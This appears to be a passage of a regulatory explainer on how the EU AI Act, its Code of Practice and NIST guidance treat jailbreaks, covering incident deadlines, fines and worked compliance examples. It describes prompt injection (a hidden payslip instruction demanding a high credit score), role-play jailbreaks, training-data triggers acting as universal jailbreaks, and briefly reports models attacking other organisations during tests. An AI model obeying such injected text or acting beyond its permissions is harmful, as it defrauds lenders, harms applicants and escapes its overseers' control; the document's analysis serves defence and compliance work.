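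A jailbreak is not a serious incident by itself. The reporting duty concerns harm, and the Code sets a deadline for each kind.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyber attacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
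| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline is counted from when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved, directly or indirectly, which may be long after the attack. If a company learned on 1 March that a criminal had used its jailbroken model in a serious cyber attack on a hospital, it would have to report by 6 March. If the attack had irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the deadline would be 3 March.

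The initial report covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company can explain later how the attacker got past the safeguards, in a root cause analysis that includes the prompts and any safeguards that failed. The company has to send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This order makes sense because investigators may need weeks to find the relevant conversation among millions.

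A company that deletes all traffic after 30 days could not reconstruct an attack that came to light in the third month after it happened. The Code asks signatories to collect relevant information before any incident occurs, but it does not say how long they should keep ordinary conversations. Its five-year retention rule covers only the information they gather for incident reporting.

Jailbreaks that could have caused a serious incident but did not are near misses. They have no deadline of their own, though a company may have to update its Model Report because of them. Amazon's findings on Fable 5 would probably have been near misses at most, since nobody reported any harm from them.

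### Is a successful jailbreak a breach of the Act?

Lawyers distinguish a duty to take adequate steps from a duty to achieve a result, and Article 55 mostly imposes duties of the first kind. Providers have to assess and mitigate risks, which means reducing them rather than eliminating them. Even the duty to ensure cybersecurity requires only an "adequate" level. A duty to prevent every jailbreak would amount to a ban, since every current model can probably be jailbroken. A separate duty to report serious incidents would also serve little purpose if every incident already proved a breach.

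The Code comes closer to requiring a result, because signatories commit to ensuring that the risks are acceptable. But an acceptable risk is still a risk. An example with invented numbers shows how much this depends on the jailbreak. Suppose a provider expects 20 serious attempts a year to use its model for a major cyber attack, and its tests suggest that 1% of them would get past the safeguards. It expects

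20 × 0.01 = 0.2

successes a year, or one every five years, and has good reasons for considering this acceptable.

Now suppose that someone finds a narrow bypass that would work in 5% of such attempts, and the provider blocks it after three weeks. Even if every attacker knew about it, the bypass would add only about

20 × 0.05 × 3/52 ≈ 0.06

successes. The provider's reasons for accepting the risk still hold, so the jailbreak is not a breach. The Fable 5 bypass looks like this case if Anthropic's account of it is right. The answer would change if any competent tester could have found the bypass before release. *Recital 114*, also in the European Commission's online edition, calls for adversarial testing before a model first reaches the market, and a quick repair does not make up for a test that the provider should have done earlier.

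If a provider knows about a universal jailbreak that works in 90% of attempts and ignores it, the expected number of successes rises to 18 a year, ninety times the original estimate. The provider can no longer claim that its safeguards mitigate the risk. A signatory would have to update its Model Report and then restore the safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. Doing nothing would very likely violate Article 55(1)(b), even if nobody had yet been harmed.

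A list of jailbreaks, such as FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5, would not be enough to prove that a real company had committed such a breach. The Commission would also have to show that the jailbroken model posed a systemic risk and that its provider had failed to respond adequately. To impose a fine, it would also have to show intent or negligence. A provider could hardly defend itself by saying it had not read the reports it received, since leaving them unread may itself be negligent.

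If a jailbreak contributes to serious harm, the provider has to report the incident, but the harm does not prove that the provider breached its obligations. An unusually skilled attacker may succeed even when the provider tested thoroughly and responded quickly. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The report can still become evidence, because the root cause analysis reveals which safeguards failed and may show whether the provider had known about the weakness. A provider that conceals the incident violates Article 55(1)(c) even if its safeguards were excellent.

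### Providers that have not signed the Code

The duties in Article 55 also bind providers that have not signed the Code. Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. It would need to show how it tests its safeguards, why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and how it would learn of an incident. It does not have to use the Code's risk tiers or its two-day reporting deadline, but it must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A provider that took a month to report an attack on a power grid would have trouble showing that it had met that standard.

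Signing the Code makes compliance with the Act easier to demonstrate but does not guarantee it. Only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that a provider complies with the duties the standard covers. Because the Code is one way to meet the Act's duties, a signatory that misses one of the Code's deadlines does not automatically violate the Act, but it would have to show that it had complied some other way.

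### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, with extra time for models that were already on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The rule on fines is in *Article 101*, in the European Commission's online edition. For a provider with annual worldwide turnover T, the maximum is

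the larger of 0.03 × T and €15 million

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission first has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. In setting the amount, it must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice, so signing the Code may reduce a fine. A provider can be fined for misleading the Commission or refusing it access to a model, even if the model's safeguards turn out to be sound. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

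Procedural rules followed in July 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request as much access as a provider's own employees have, including to a model's weights. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the Commission's tests. This is particularly useful for testing jailbreaks, because a provider that could read the test prompts could block them. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It generally has five years from the end of the conduct to act, though its investigative steps can restart that period.

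In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. If a case like Fable 5 arose in Europe, officials would therefore need initial evidence that the provider had neglected a duty, not just evidence of a jailbreak.

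So far the Commission has mostly asked for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, gives the date as 29 August, but at least some requests were sent earlier, because Borak (2026) reported on them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

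The number of companies that received questions about safety is also unclear. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). According to Mondaq, the Commission asked those 30 or so companies about copyright and training data, and sent separate requests about safety and security to developers of some of the most advanced models. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers before the regulator, also reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

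Those questions seem to be more about theft and outside testing than about jailbreaks. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, which relies on reporting by Euractiv, describes questions about how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model and what access they give outside evaluators. The answers may still reveal something about jailbreaks, since outside evaluators often look for them.

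OpenAI and Anthropic also had to answer questions about incidents in which their models attacked other organisations during tests, although no user had jailbroken the models. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts doubt whether the Act covers tests before a model's release, while a Commission official argues that it can if a model escapes and affects the EU market. This doubt does not apply to jailbreaks of models already on sale in the EU.

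The Commission's statements have been tougher than its actions. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. In mid-October, the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies and had not announced a fine or a finding that any of them had broken the rules.

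### Is the Code too vague or too heavy?

Much of the Code's text supports the complaint that it is too vague. Measure 5.1 requires "sufficiently robust" safeguards but sets no maximum success rate for attacks or minimum amount of red-teaming. Companies define their own risk tiers and decide whether their models are acceptable. Two companies could therefore release equally vulnerable models and each claim to comply.

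One reply is that a fixed limit on the success rate of jailbreaks would be worse. Success rates vary so much between tests that a company could meet almost any limit by choosing an easy test. If the Commission prescribed the test as well, companies could train their models to pass it. Under the Code, companies have to explain their choices in the Model Report, and the Commission can ask for more samples of the tests or run its own.

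This is a good argument against a single number, but it does not justify leaving the attacker undefined. For theft, the Code describes one type of attacker in detail, as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. It has no such description of jailbreakers, and each company works from its own scenarios. FAR.AI could establish only that a universal jailbreak of the two best-defended models on its leaderboard would cost more than about $14,200, a lower bound that is a tiny fraction of the €1 million budget. A common description of the jailbreaker would make companies' tests easier to compare without prescribing safeguards.

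Others find the Code too demanding. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code went far beyond the Act. The Code does go further than the Act on outside testing. Article 55 does not specify who must do the adversarial testing, and recital 114 allows either internal or external testing as appropriate, while the Code normally requires both. But a company that objects can decline to sign and instead show that its own approach is adequate.

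The Code also reduces the work. Small companies can provide less detail, and a company does not have to repeat assessments that are still valid. A new model does not need new outside evaluations if it is similar to one that has already passed and is no more dangerous. To use this last exemption, the company compares the two models' capabilities with benchmarks, but for their safeguards it only has to be unaware of any difference that would materially increase the risk. A company that has not tested the new model against jailbreaks could therefore qualify without knowing that the model is easier to break.

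If the compute threshold stays where it is, the burden will spread to many companies that the drafters never had in mind. The chairs asked the Commission to prevent this by updating the threshold or making it easier for companies to contest their classification. They also wanted regular reviews of the Code, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A new attack can spread within days, so even that schedule is slow, which is another reason to keep specific techniques out of the text.

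A flexible code depends heavily on regulators who can tell a good test from a poor one. The chairs recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the office had 140 staff, 40 of them working on safety, before the enforcement powers took effect. The office can appoint outside experts to test models, and it has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. But with so few specialists of its own, it may often have to rely on providers' accounts of how well their safeguards work.

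## What the EU AI Act asks of systems built on a model

Most companies that offer a chatbot buy access to a model they did not develop and add a system prompt, documents and perhaps some tools. They then sell or use the result, which the AI Act calls an AI system. Their duties depend mainly on what the system is for, and Article 55 does not apply to them.

The strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and a system can also be high-risk under the product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. EBX News' *The European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024) gives recruitment, loan decisions and autonomous robots as examples. The system's provider has most of the duties. A company that uses the system in its work is a deployer and has fewer duties, and one company can be both.

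The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, as William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that people must now wait longer for important safeguards. Until December 2027, no high-risk duty under the Act requires a bank's credit-scoring assistant to be tested against jailbreaks.

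### Misuse that a provider should expect

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act defines this as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. Jailbreaking fits this definition well. People have shared jailbreaks publicly for years, so a provider could hardly claim in 2027 that jailbreaking was unforeseeable. Although it cannot foresee every prompt, it can expect role-play, unusual formats and gradual escalation, and test for them.

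The definition does not depend on who misuses the system or whether they mean harm, so it can cover misuse by a customer, an employee or a bored teenager.

The provider must also tell deployers what levels of robustness and cybersecurity to expect, how it measured them, and which foreseeable circumstances could affect the system. An attack success rate would be an obvious figure to include, with a description of the test that produced it.

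### Does a registered user count as an attacker?

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 5 comes closest to covering jailbreaks. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, results or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The paragraph also lists attacks that technical measures must address where appropriate, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

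A criminal who breaks into a bank's server and rewrites the system prompt is clearly an unauthorised third party, but it is less clear whether the paragraph covers a registered user who types a jailbreak into the chat window.

| Phrase | Reading that excludes the user | Reading that includes the user |
|---|---|---|
| "Unauthorised third parties" | The company gave the user an account, which is authorisation. An employee is not a third party either. | The account permits ordinary use. It does not permit anyone to change the outputs by exploiting a weakness. |
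| "Inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" | The Act's examples are "adversarial examples or model evasion", terms that traditionally describe inputs a model misreads. A jailbroken model may understand the request perfectly well. | The developer trained the model to refuse, so answering is a mistake, and the user designed the prompt to cause it. |

The broader reading of "unauthorised", which includes account holders who exceed their permissions, is more convincing. Under the narrower reading, attackers would no longer count as unauthorised once they signed up, and a company could reduce its duty to defend a system by giving more people accounts. Security engineers likewise treat privilege escalation by a legitimate user as an attack.

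"Third parties" is harder to read broadly. A bank's loan officer who jailbreaks the bank's own system is hard to call a third party. *Knowledge-Augmented Reasoning for EUAIA Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) counts curious users, and even harmless ones whose prompts happen to produce bad output, among a model's adversaries. That list is sensible for an engineer, but Article 15(5) requires an attempt to exploit the system, and a harmless user makes no such attempt. Such accidents fit better under the general duty of robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise distinguishes adversarial causes of unintended outputs from natural ones, such as inputs that differ from the training data.

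The word "mistake" matters less because Article 15's list of attacks is not exhaustive and includes "model flaws", which could cover a gap in safety training. *Regulating AI Agents* considers the article broad enough to cover many kinds of adversarial use but finds the list poorly suited to agents, which use tools to carry out tasks.

The Omnibus can be used to argue either way about whether Article 15's duty of resilience covers jailbreaks. Its recital on intimate imagery mentions "circumvention" of safeguards, but legislators left Article 15 unchanged, so a defence lawyer could argue that they would have mentioned jailbreaks there if they had meant to include them. However, the same recital treats circumvention by users as something a provider should foresee, which supports including it in the duty.

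No court has decided between the readings, because the duty does not apply yet. A provider would be unwise to ignore jailbreaks on the basis of the narrow reading, since Article 9 covers misuse by authorised users anyway. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* gives the maximum fine for breaching Article 15 as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The unfinished cybersecurity standard

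A technical standard could settle much of this in practice. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing one on cybersecurity for AI systems, called prEN 18282. Germany's standards body, DIN, published the draft on 15 May 2026 and gave 15 July as the end of the public enquiry, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A draft does not create the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard, because the presumption takes effect only once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal.

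StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* summarises the draft standard's scope, repeating the list of attacks in Article 15(5) almost word for word. The summary therefore does not settle the question about registered users, though the detailed requirements may. According to DIN, the standard covers weaknesses specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards.

Any gap in the first edition could last for a while. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that if the enquiry has a positive outcome, they will skip the formal vote and deal with comments in the next version. Even if a national body points out that the draft neglects jailbreaks by users, the first edition might not correct this.

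The Omnibus also confirms another way to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that falls under that law and meets its conditions counts as meeting those requirements, to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers them. The duty to consider misuse under Article 9 still applies.

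### A credit-scoring assistant

Suppose a bank buys access to a general-purpose model and builds an assistant that reads loan applications, scores the applicants and explains the scores to loan officers. The bank is then both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. From 2 December 2027, it must assess foreseeable misuse and make the system suitably robust. If a software company built the assistant and sold it to the bank, those duties would fall mainly on the software company.

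One applicant hides an instruction in white text on a payslip, telling the assistant to give a high score. This is prompt injection, and Article 15(5) covers it on either reading of the article, because an outsider has designed an input to make the model make a mistake. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) contains draft compliance questions for hiring systems, including one on whether the provider has protocols against this trick.

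A loan officer might instead use role-play to make the assistant score people by ethnic origin, which it would normally refuse to do. On the narrow reading, Article 15(5) does not cover this because the officer is an authorised employee, but the bank still has to consider it under Article 9.

If applicants lose loans as a result, the bank may also have to report the case. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, including infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights. As with Article 55, the duty depends on the harm, so *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) describes Article 73 as linked to attacks only implicitly, through their possible consequences.

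Article 25 requires the bank and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the bank needs to comply. The Act exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models. A bank that downloads an open model therefore still needs an agreement, and it is unclear how it would get a suitable one from a developer that simply posts the weights online.

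If the bank instead starts with a finished office assistant and turns it into a credit scorer, the bank becomes the provider of the new high-risk system. The original provider must give the bank documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes, which would seem to include any reliable jailbreak it hasn't fixed. But the original provider doesn't have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A bank that ignores such a restriction still takes on all the duties of a provider, but has no right to the original provider's help.

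### A retailer's chatbot

A shop's chatbot that answers questions about deliveries is not high-risk, so the duties in Articles 9, 15 and 73 do not apply. Its provider must ensure that customers are told they are talking to a machine, and rules on marking AI-generated content may apply, but these rules have little to do with jailbreaks.

If a customer jailbreaks the chatbot and gets it to write malware, the retailer has probably not broken the AI Act. The model's provider may have duties under Article 55 if the model is powerful enough. If it isn't, the Act may not require anyone to make this chatbot resistant to jailbreaks. That is reasonable if the chatbot can only embarrass the retailer, but less so if it can see customers' accounts or issue refunds. Data protection law would then require the retailer to secure the personal data.

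Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office generally supervises a system if the same corporate group developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office would therefore usually supervise a chatbot sold by the model's own developer, while national authorities would still supervise the retailer's chatbot.

Adding image editing could bring the retailer under a much stricter rule. A tool that shows customers how clothes would look on them edits photographs of real people, and someone may try to use it to make nude images of them.

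### An image application

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies whether or not the system is high-risk. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council and the European Parliament added it during the 2026 negotiations.

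An app whose purpose is to produce such images is illegal. A general image app is illegal if it both lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and can produce prohibited output as a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification. The ban therefore requires providers to take reasonable measures against misuse, including, according to its recital, foreseeable circumvention.

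These conditions fit prompt-based jailbreaks closely. Typing a prompt doesn't modify the model, so a provider cannot dismiss a jailbreak as tampering. Retraining an open model until it stops refusing looks much more like a significant technical modification. The word "reproducible" suggests that a single isolated result is not enough, though the Act doesn't specify a success rate.

It is less clear how well the safeguards have to work. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the output, which could make almost any general image generator with a working jailbreak illegal. The recital accepts state-of-the-art measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the output. This standard is easier to apply to real systems, but a recital cannot replace the article. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission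 has published draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

Suppose testers of an app need thousands of attempts to get a prohibited image, and the company blocks the technique within days. That company has a good case that its safeguards are adequate. A company has almost no case if a publicly posted prompt works half the time on its app and it ignores complaints for months, because the Act also requires safeguards that correct observed or reported misuse.

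The recital suggests measures such as refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, systems for reporting abuse, and usage restrictions, though William Fry doubts that a provider could rely on contract terms alone. Testers who try to produce child sexual abuse material could commit a crime. The Omnibus leaves room for legitimate red-teaming where national law provides a defence, so a company has to check that law before testing.

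A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make such material, including by circumventing the system's safeguards. The Act exempts individuals from deployers' duties when they act for purely personal reasons. Someone who jailbreaks an app at home therefore mostly risks prosecution under national criminal law, while the app's provider must still justify its safeguards under the Act.

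The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies, so one with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €1.4 million.

### When the safeguard belongs to the model's provider

The bank, the retailer and the image company all depend on safety training that another company did. They cannot retrain a hosted model, and they usually cannot inspect its classifiers or decide how strict they are. The provider can also change the classifiers without asking, as Anthropic did after the Fable 5 bypass, so the bank has to keep repeating its tests.

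A contract can help with this. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* suggests asking what the supplier discloses about the model's vulnerabilities, which technical measures prevent or detect attacks, and which contractual safeguards cover the system's whole life. A company could also ask for notice before safeguards change, and for permission to red-team the model without losing its account, since the supplier's monitoring may otherwise flag the tests as misuse. A small company may have little power to negotiate such terms. Even a good contract leaves the legal duty with the high-risk system's provider, because the agreement under Article 25 exists to help that provider comply.

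The company has much more control over what a successful jailbreak can do. The bank could use conventional software to calculate the score from fixed fields, and use the model only to explain it. The loan officer's role-play might then produce an offensive explanation, but it could not change the score. The retailer could limit the chatbot to the logged-in customer's orders. The image company could run its own classifier on every finished picture, which would work even if the model failed to refuse the request. All three could keep their own records of suspicious use, within the limits of data protection law.

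The company can take these measures without the model provider's help, but they cannot make every model suitable for every task. If the remaining risk is too high and the provider will not improve its safeguards, the company can choose another model or do the job without one.

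## How the NIST AI Risk Management Framework treats jailbreaks

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is general guidance for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. A company can use it to decide whether a model is safe enough for a job and to record its reasons, whether or not the AI Act applies. The framework appeared less than two months after ChatGPT and does not mention jailbreaks by name. NIST dealt with them in later documents, mainly a 2024 supplement on generative AI and a 2025 report on attacks.

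### The four functions

The framework treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. It divides risk management into four functions, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) breaks down into numbered outcomes.

| Function | What it covers | What it means for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, responsibilities and relations with suppliers | Deciding what the system must refuse and who can switch it off |
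| Map | The system's purpose, users, components and possible harms | Working out what someone could gain by jailbreaking it |
| Measure | Testing the system and tracking its risks | Finding out how often attacks succeed |
| Manage | Choosing responses, monitoring the system and handling incidents | Acting on the attacks that work |

Govern applies throughout the other three functions. Most organisations would start with it and then move to Map, but they may work in a different order, repeat steps and pursue only some of the outcomes. Each outcome describes a result and leaves the method open. Under Map 5.1, for example, the organisation documents the likelihood and size of each possible impact. A small company could do this on one page, though a model developer might need a whole department for it.

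### Safe, secure and resilient

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and jailbreaks mainly concern two of them, "safe" and "secure and resilient". NIST describes a secure system as one that maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. This does not clearly cover a customer who jailbreaks a chatbot through an ordinary account, because the customer is allowed to use the chatbot. For the same reason, it is unclear whether Article 15 of the AI Act covers registered users. Resilience fits jailbreaks better, because NIST extends it to unexpected or adversarial use, including abuse and misuse of the model.

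Two outcomes under the Measure function apply these characteristics. One of them, Measure 2.7, calls for the organisation to evaluate and document the system's security and resilience. Under a literal reading, a company could meet this outcome even if every jailbreak it tested worked, as long as it documented the result.

Measure 2.6, on safety, is more demanding. It expects the organisation to evaluate the system regularly and demonstrate that it is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that the system can fail safely. This is the closest the framework comes to a pass/fail standard, but NIST deliberately leaves each organisation to choose its own tolerance because it considers acceptable risk to depend on the use. NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can waste resources, though it recommends stopping development and deployment if severe harm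 is already occurring or a catastrophe is possible.

### The Generative AI Profile

A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology or setting. In July 2024, NIST published a profile for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), numbered AI 600-1 and better known by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile. NIST wrote it under an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the profile is still available.

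The profile describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Under "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content", it defines jailbreaking as manipulating prompts to get around output controls. It covers prompt injection under "Information Security", but notes that jailbreaking is also relevant to that risk, as well as to privacy, abusive images and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A company that divides work by these headings could still give prompt injection to security engineers and jailbreaks to content moderators, although both problems often call for the same tests and filters.

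The profile then suggests numbered actions for many of the framework's outcomes, and NIST labels each action with the risks it addresses. In the selection below, "GV" stands for Govern and "MS" for Measure.

| Action | What it suggests | Risk labels |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.2-002 | Evaluate how robust the safety measures are, before and after deployment, internally and externally | CBRN, information security |
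| GV-1.3-002 | Set minimum thresholds for approving deployment | CBRN, confabulation, dangerous content |
| GV-1.3-007 | Plan how to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk | CBRN, information security, information integrity |
| GV-3.2-003 | Define which kinds of query the system should refuse | Human-AI configuration |
| GV-3.2-005 | Use threat modelling to anticipate risks | CBRN, information security |
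| GV-4.1-002 | Set procedures for measuring risk, including exercises such as red-teaming or independent evaluation | CBRN, value chain |

Only one of these six actions has the dangerous-content label, even though NIST defines jailbreaking under that heading. A company that searched the profile by that label would find the advice on thresholds but miss the advice on red-teaming and on testing safety measures, so it would do better to choose actions by what they do.

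The Measure actions address jailbreaks more directly. MS-2.6-007 suggests regularly evaluating whether people can circumvent the system's safety measures, which is in effect jailbreak testing. MS-2.7-007 suggests red-teaming against prompt injection and abuse of the system to attack others, for example by generating malicious code. Neither action specifies how many attempts to make or what success rate would be too high.

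Parts of the profile are out of date. It cites research in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine did. That finding applied to the models of the time, and two years later Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The profile also leaves out speculative risks from more advanced systems. A company that maps its risks in 2026 needs current evidence about what its model can do, because the profile's assessments may understate how serious a jailbreak now is.

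### Misuse as a separate goal

NIST's 2025 report on attacks, which supplied the definition of a jailbreak used earlier, sorts attacks on generative AI by what the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues list four goals:

- disrupting the system so that other people can't use it properly
- making it produce wrong or manipulated results
- extracting private or proprietary information
- enabling misuse, by getting around restrictions that the system's owner has imposed.

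The first three correspond to availability, integrity and confidentiality, the traditional concerns of computer security. The fourth is specific to generative AI. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to obtain malware may leave the service running, its data private and its answers to other users correct, so a security review limited to the first three could miss the attack.

Vassilev and colleagues define misuse by the restriction bypassed rather than the harm caused, because the same techniques often work against restrictions on very different subjects. This makes the category useful for organising attacks and defences, but a company deciding which jailbreak to deal with first needs a severity scale, such as those from Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum.

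The report also connects jailbreaks with attacks on training data. An attacker who plants suitable material in that data may be able to teach the model a hidden trigger, a word or phrase that later works as a universal jailbreak. Ordinary red-teaming is unlikely to find the trigger, since testers would have to guess it. A buyer therefore has reason to ask where the training data came from as well as how the model performed in tests.

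Vassilev and colleagues set out the limits of each defence as well as its benefits. Tests may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck can do. A model that screens prompts or answers can also be attacked, and may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. Rewriting the user's prompt before the model receives it can be expensive or make the answers worse. Restricting the number of queries makes it harder to search for a jailbreak, but also hampers legitimate work.

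The report also recommends designing applications on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can use it, because current models remain highly vulnerable. This may be its most useful advice for companies that cannot retrain the model they use, such as the retailer with a chatbot.

NIST planned to update the report every year. In November 2026, the report's publication page still listed the March 2025 edition and no newer one, so the report does not cover the newest attacks.

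### Guidance on misuse, cybersecurity and incidents

Other NIST documents cover parts of the problem, and several are drafts. The second public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), from January 2025, is for developers of general models that people could use for serious harm. It has separate appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. It is more relevant to a company like Anthropic than to a shop that uses a chatbot.

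The Cyber AI Profile adds priorities for AI to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used guide to protecting computer systems. NIST took comments on a preliminary draft until 30 January 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft ranks each outcome as a high, moderate or foundational priority. NIST is also preparing overlays that adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI systems. These documents should suit companies that already organise their security around NIST's frameworks, since they can cover jailbreaks in their existing routines.

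NIST's guidance on incidents doesn't yet clearly cover jailbreaks. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices concern agents that take significant actions without being instructed to. An action that an adversary causes through prompt injection counts as instructed. By the same logic, an agent carrying out a jailbreaker's request would not primarily be an incident of this kind. Some of the practices would still help, because narrow permissions and a fast way to shut an agent down also limit the damage after a jailbreak.

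NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to responding to computer security incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and Part B, which NIST is still only considering, would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. A jailbreak that makes an assistant reveal other customers' records would fit Part A, while one that produces instructions for a crime would fit Part B better.

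NIST is revising the AI RMF. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to the updated web page for NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). Those changes need not affect the framework's outcomes on safety and security. In August 2026, the page still described the revision as in progress. NIST had also released a concept note in April for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to its main *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

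### One jailbreak through all four functions

Suppose a phone company builds an assistant to answer questions about bills, using a model that another company hosts. A fraudster could jailbreak it to write phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords. These messages might be especially convincing because the assistant has access to the company's real billing notices and could imitate them.

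Under Govern, the company writes a policy that the assistant must refuse to draft messages asking for passwords (GV-3.2-003). It makes one manager responsible for approving the launch and for shutting the assistant down if necessary. It allows the launch only if fewer than 1% of test attacks produce a usable phishing message (GV-1.3-002). Its contract with the model's supplier sets security requirements (GV-6.1-004), and the company adds a right to be told when the safeguards change.

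Under Map, the company describes who uses the assistant and what the assistant can access. Customers can read their own bills through it, but it cannot send messages to anyone else. The company concludes that a jailbreak would expose little private data but could help someone defraud its customers. It records phishing as a moderately likely risk that could cause serious harm.

Under Measure, testers try role-play and gradual escalation in 200 conversations, and 12 of the conversations (6%) produce a usable phishing message. The company then adds a classifier that checks every answer. In a new round of 200 conversations, one attack succeeds (0.5%).

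That is below the threshold, but the sample is small. The company can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate for attacks like these is below about 2.3%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, it would need about 473 conversations with no more than one success. NIST recommends including measures of uncertainty in such assessments, so the test report should give the 2.3% upper bound as well as the observed rate of 0.5%.

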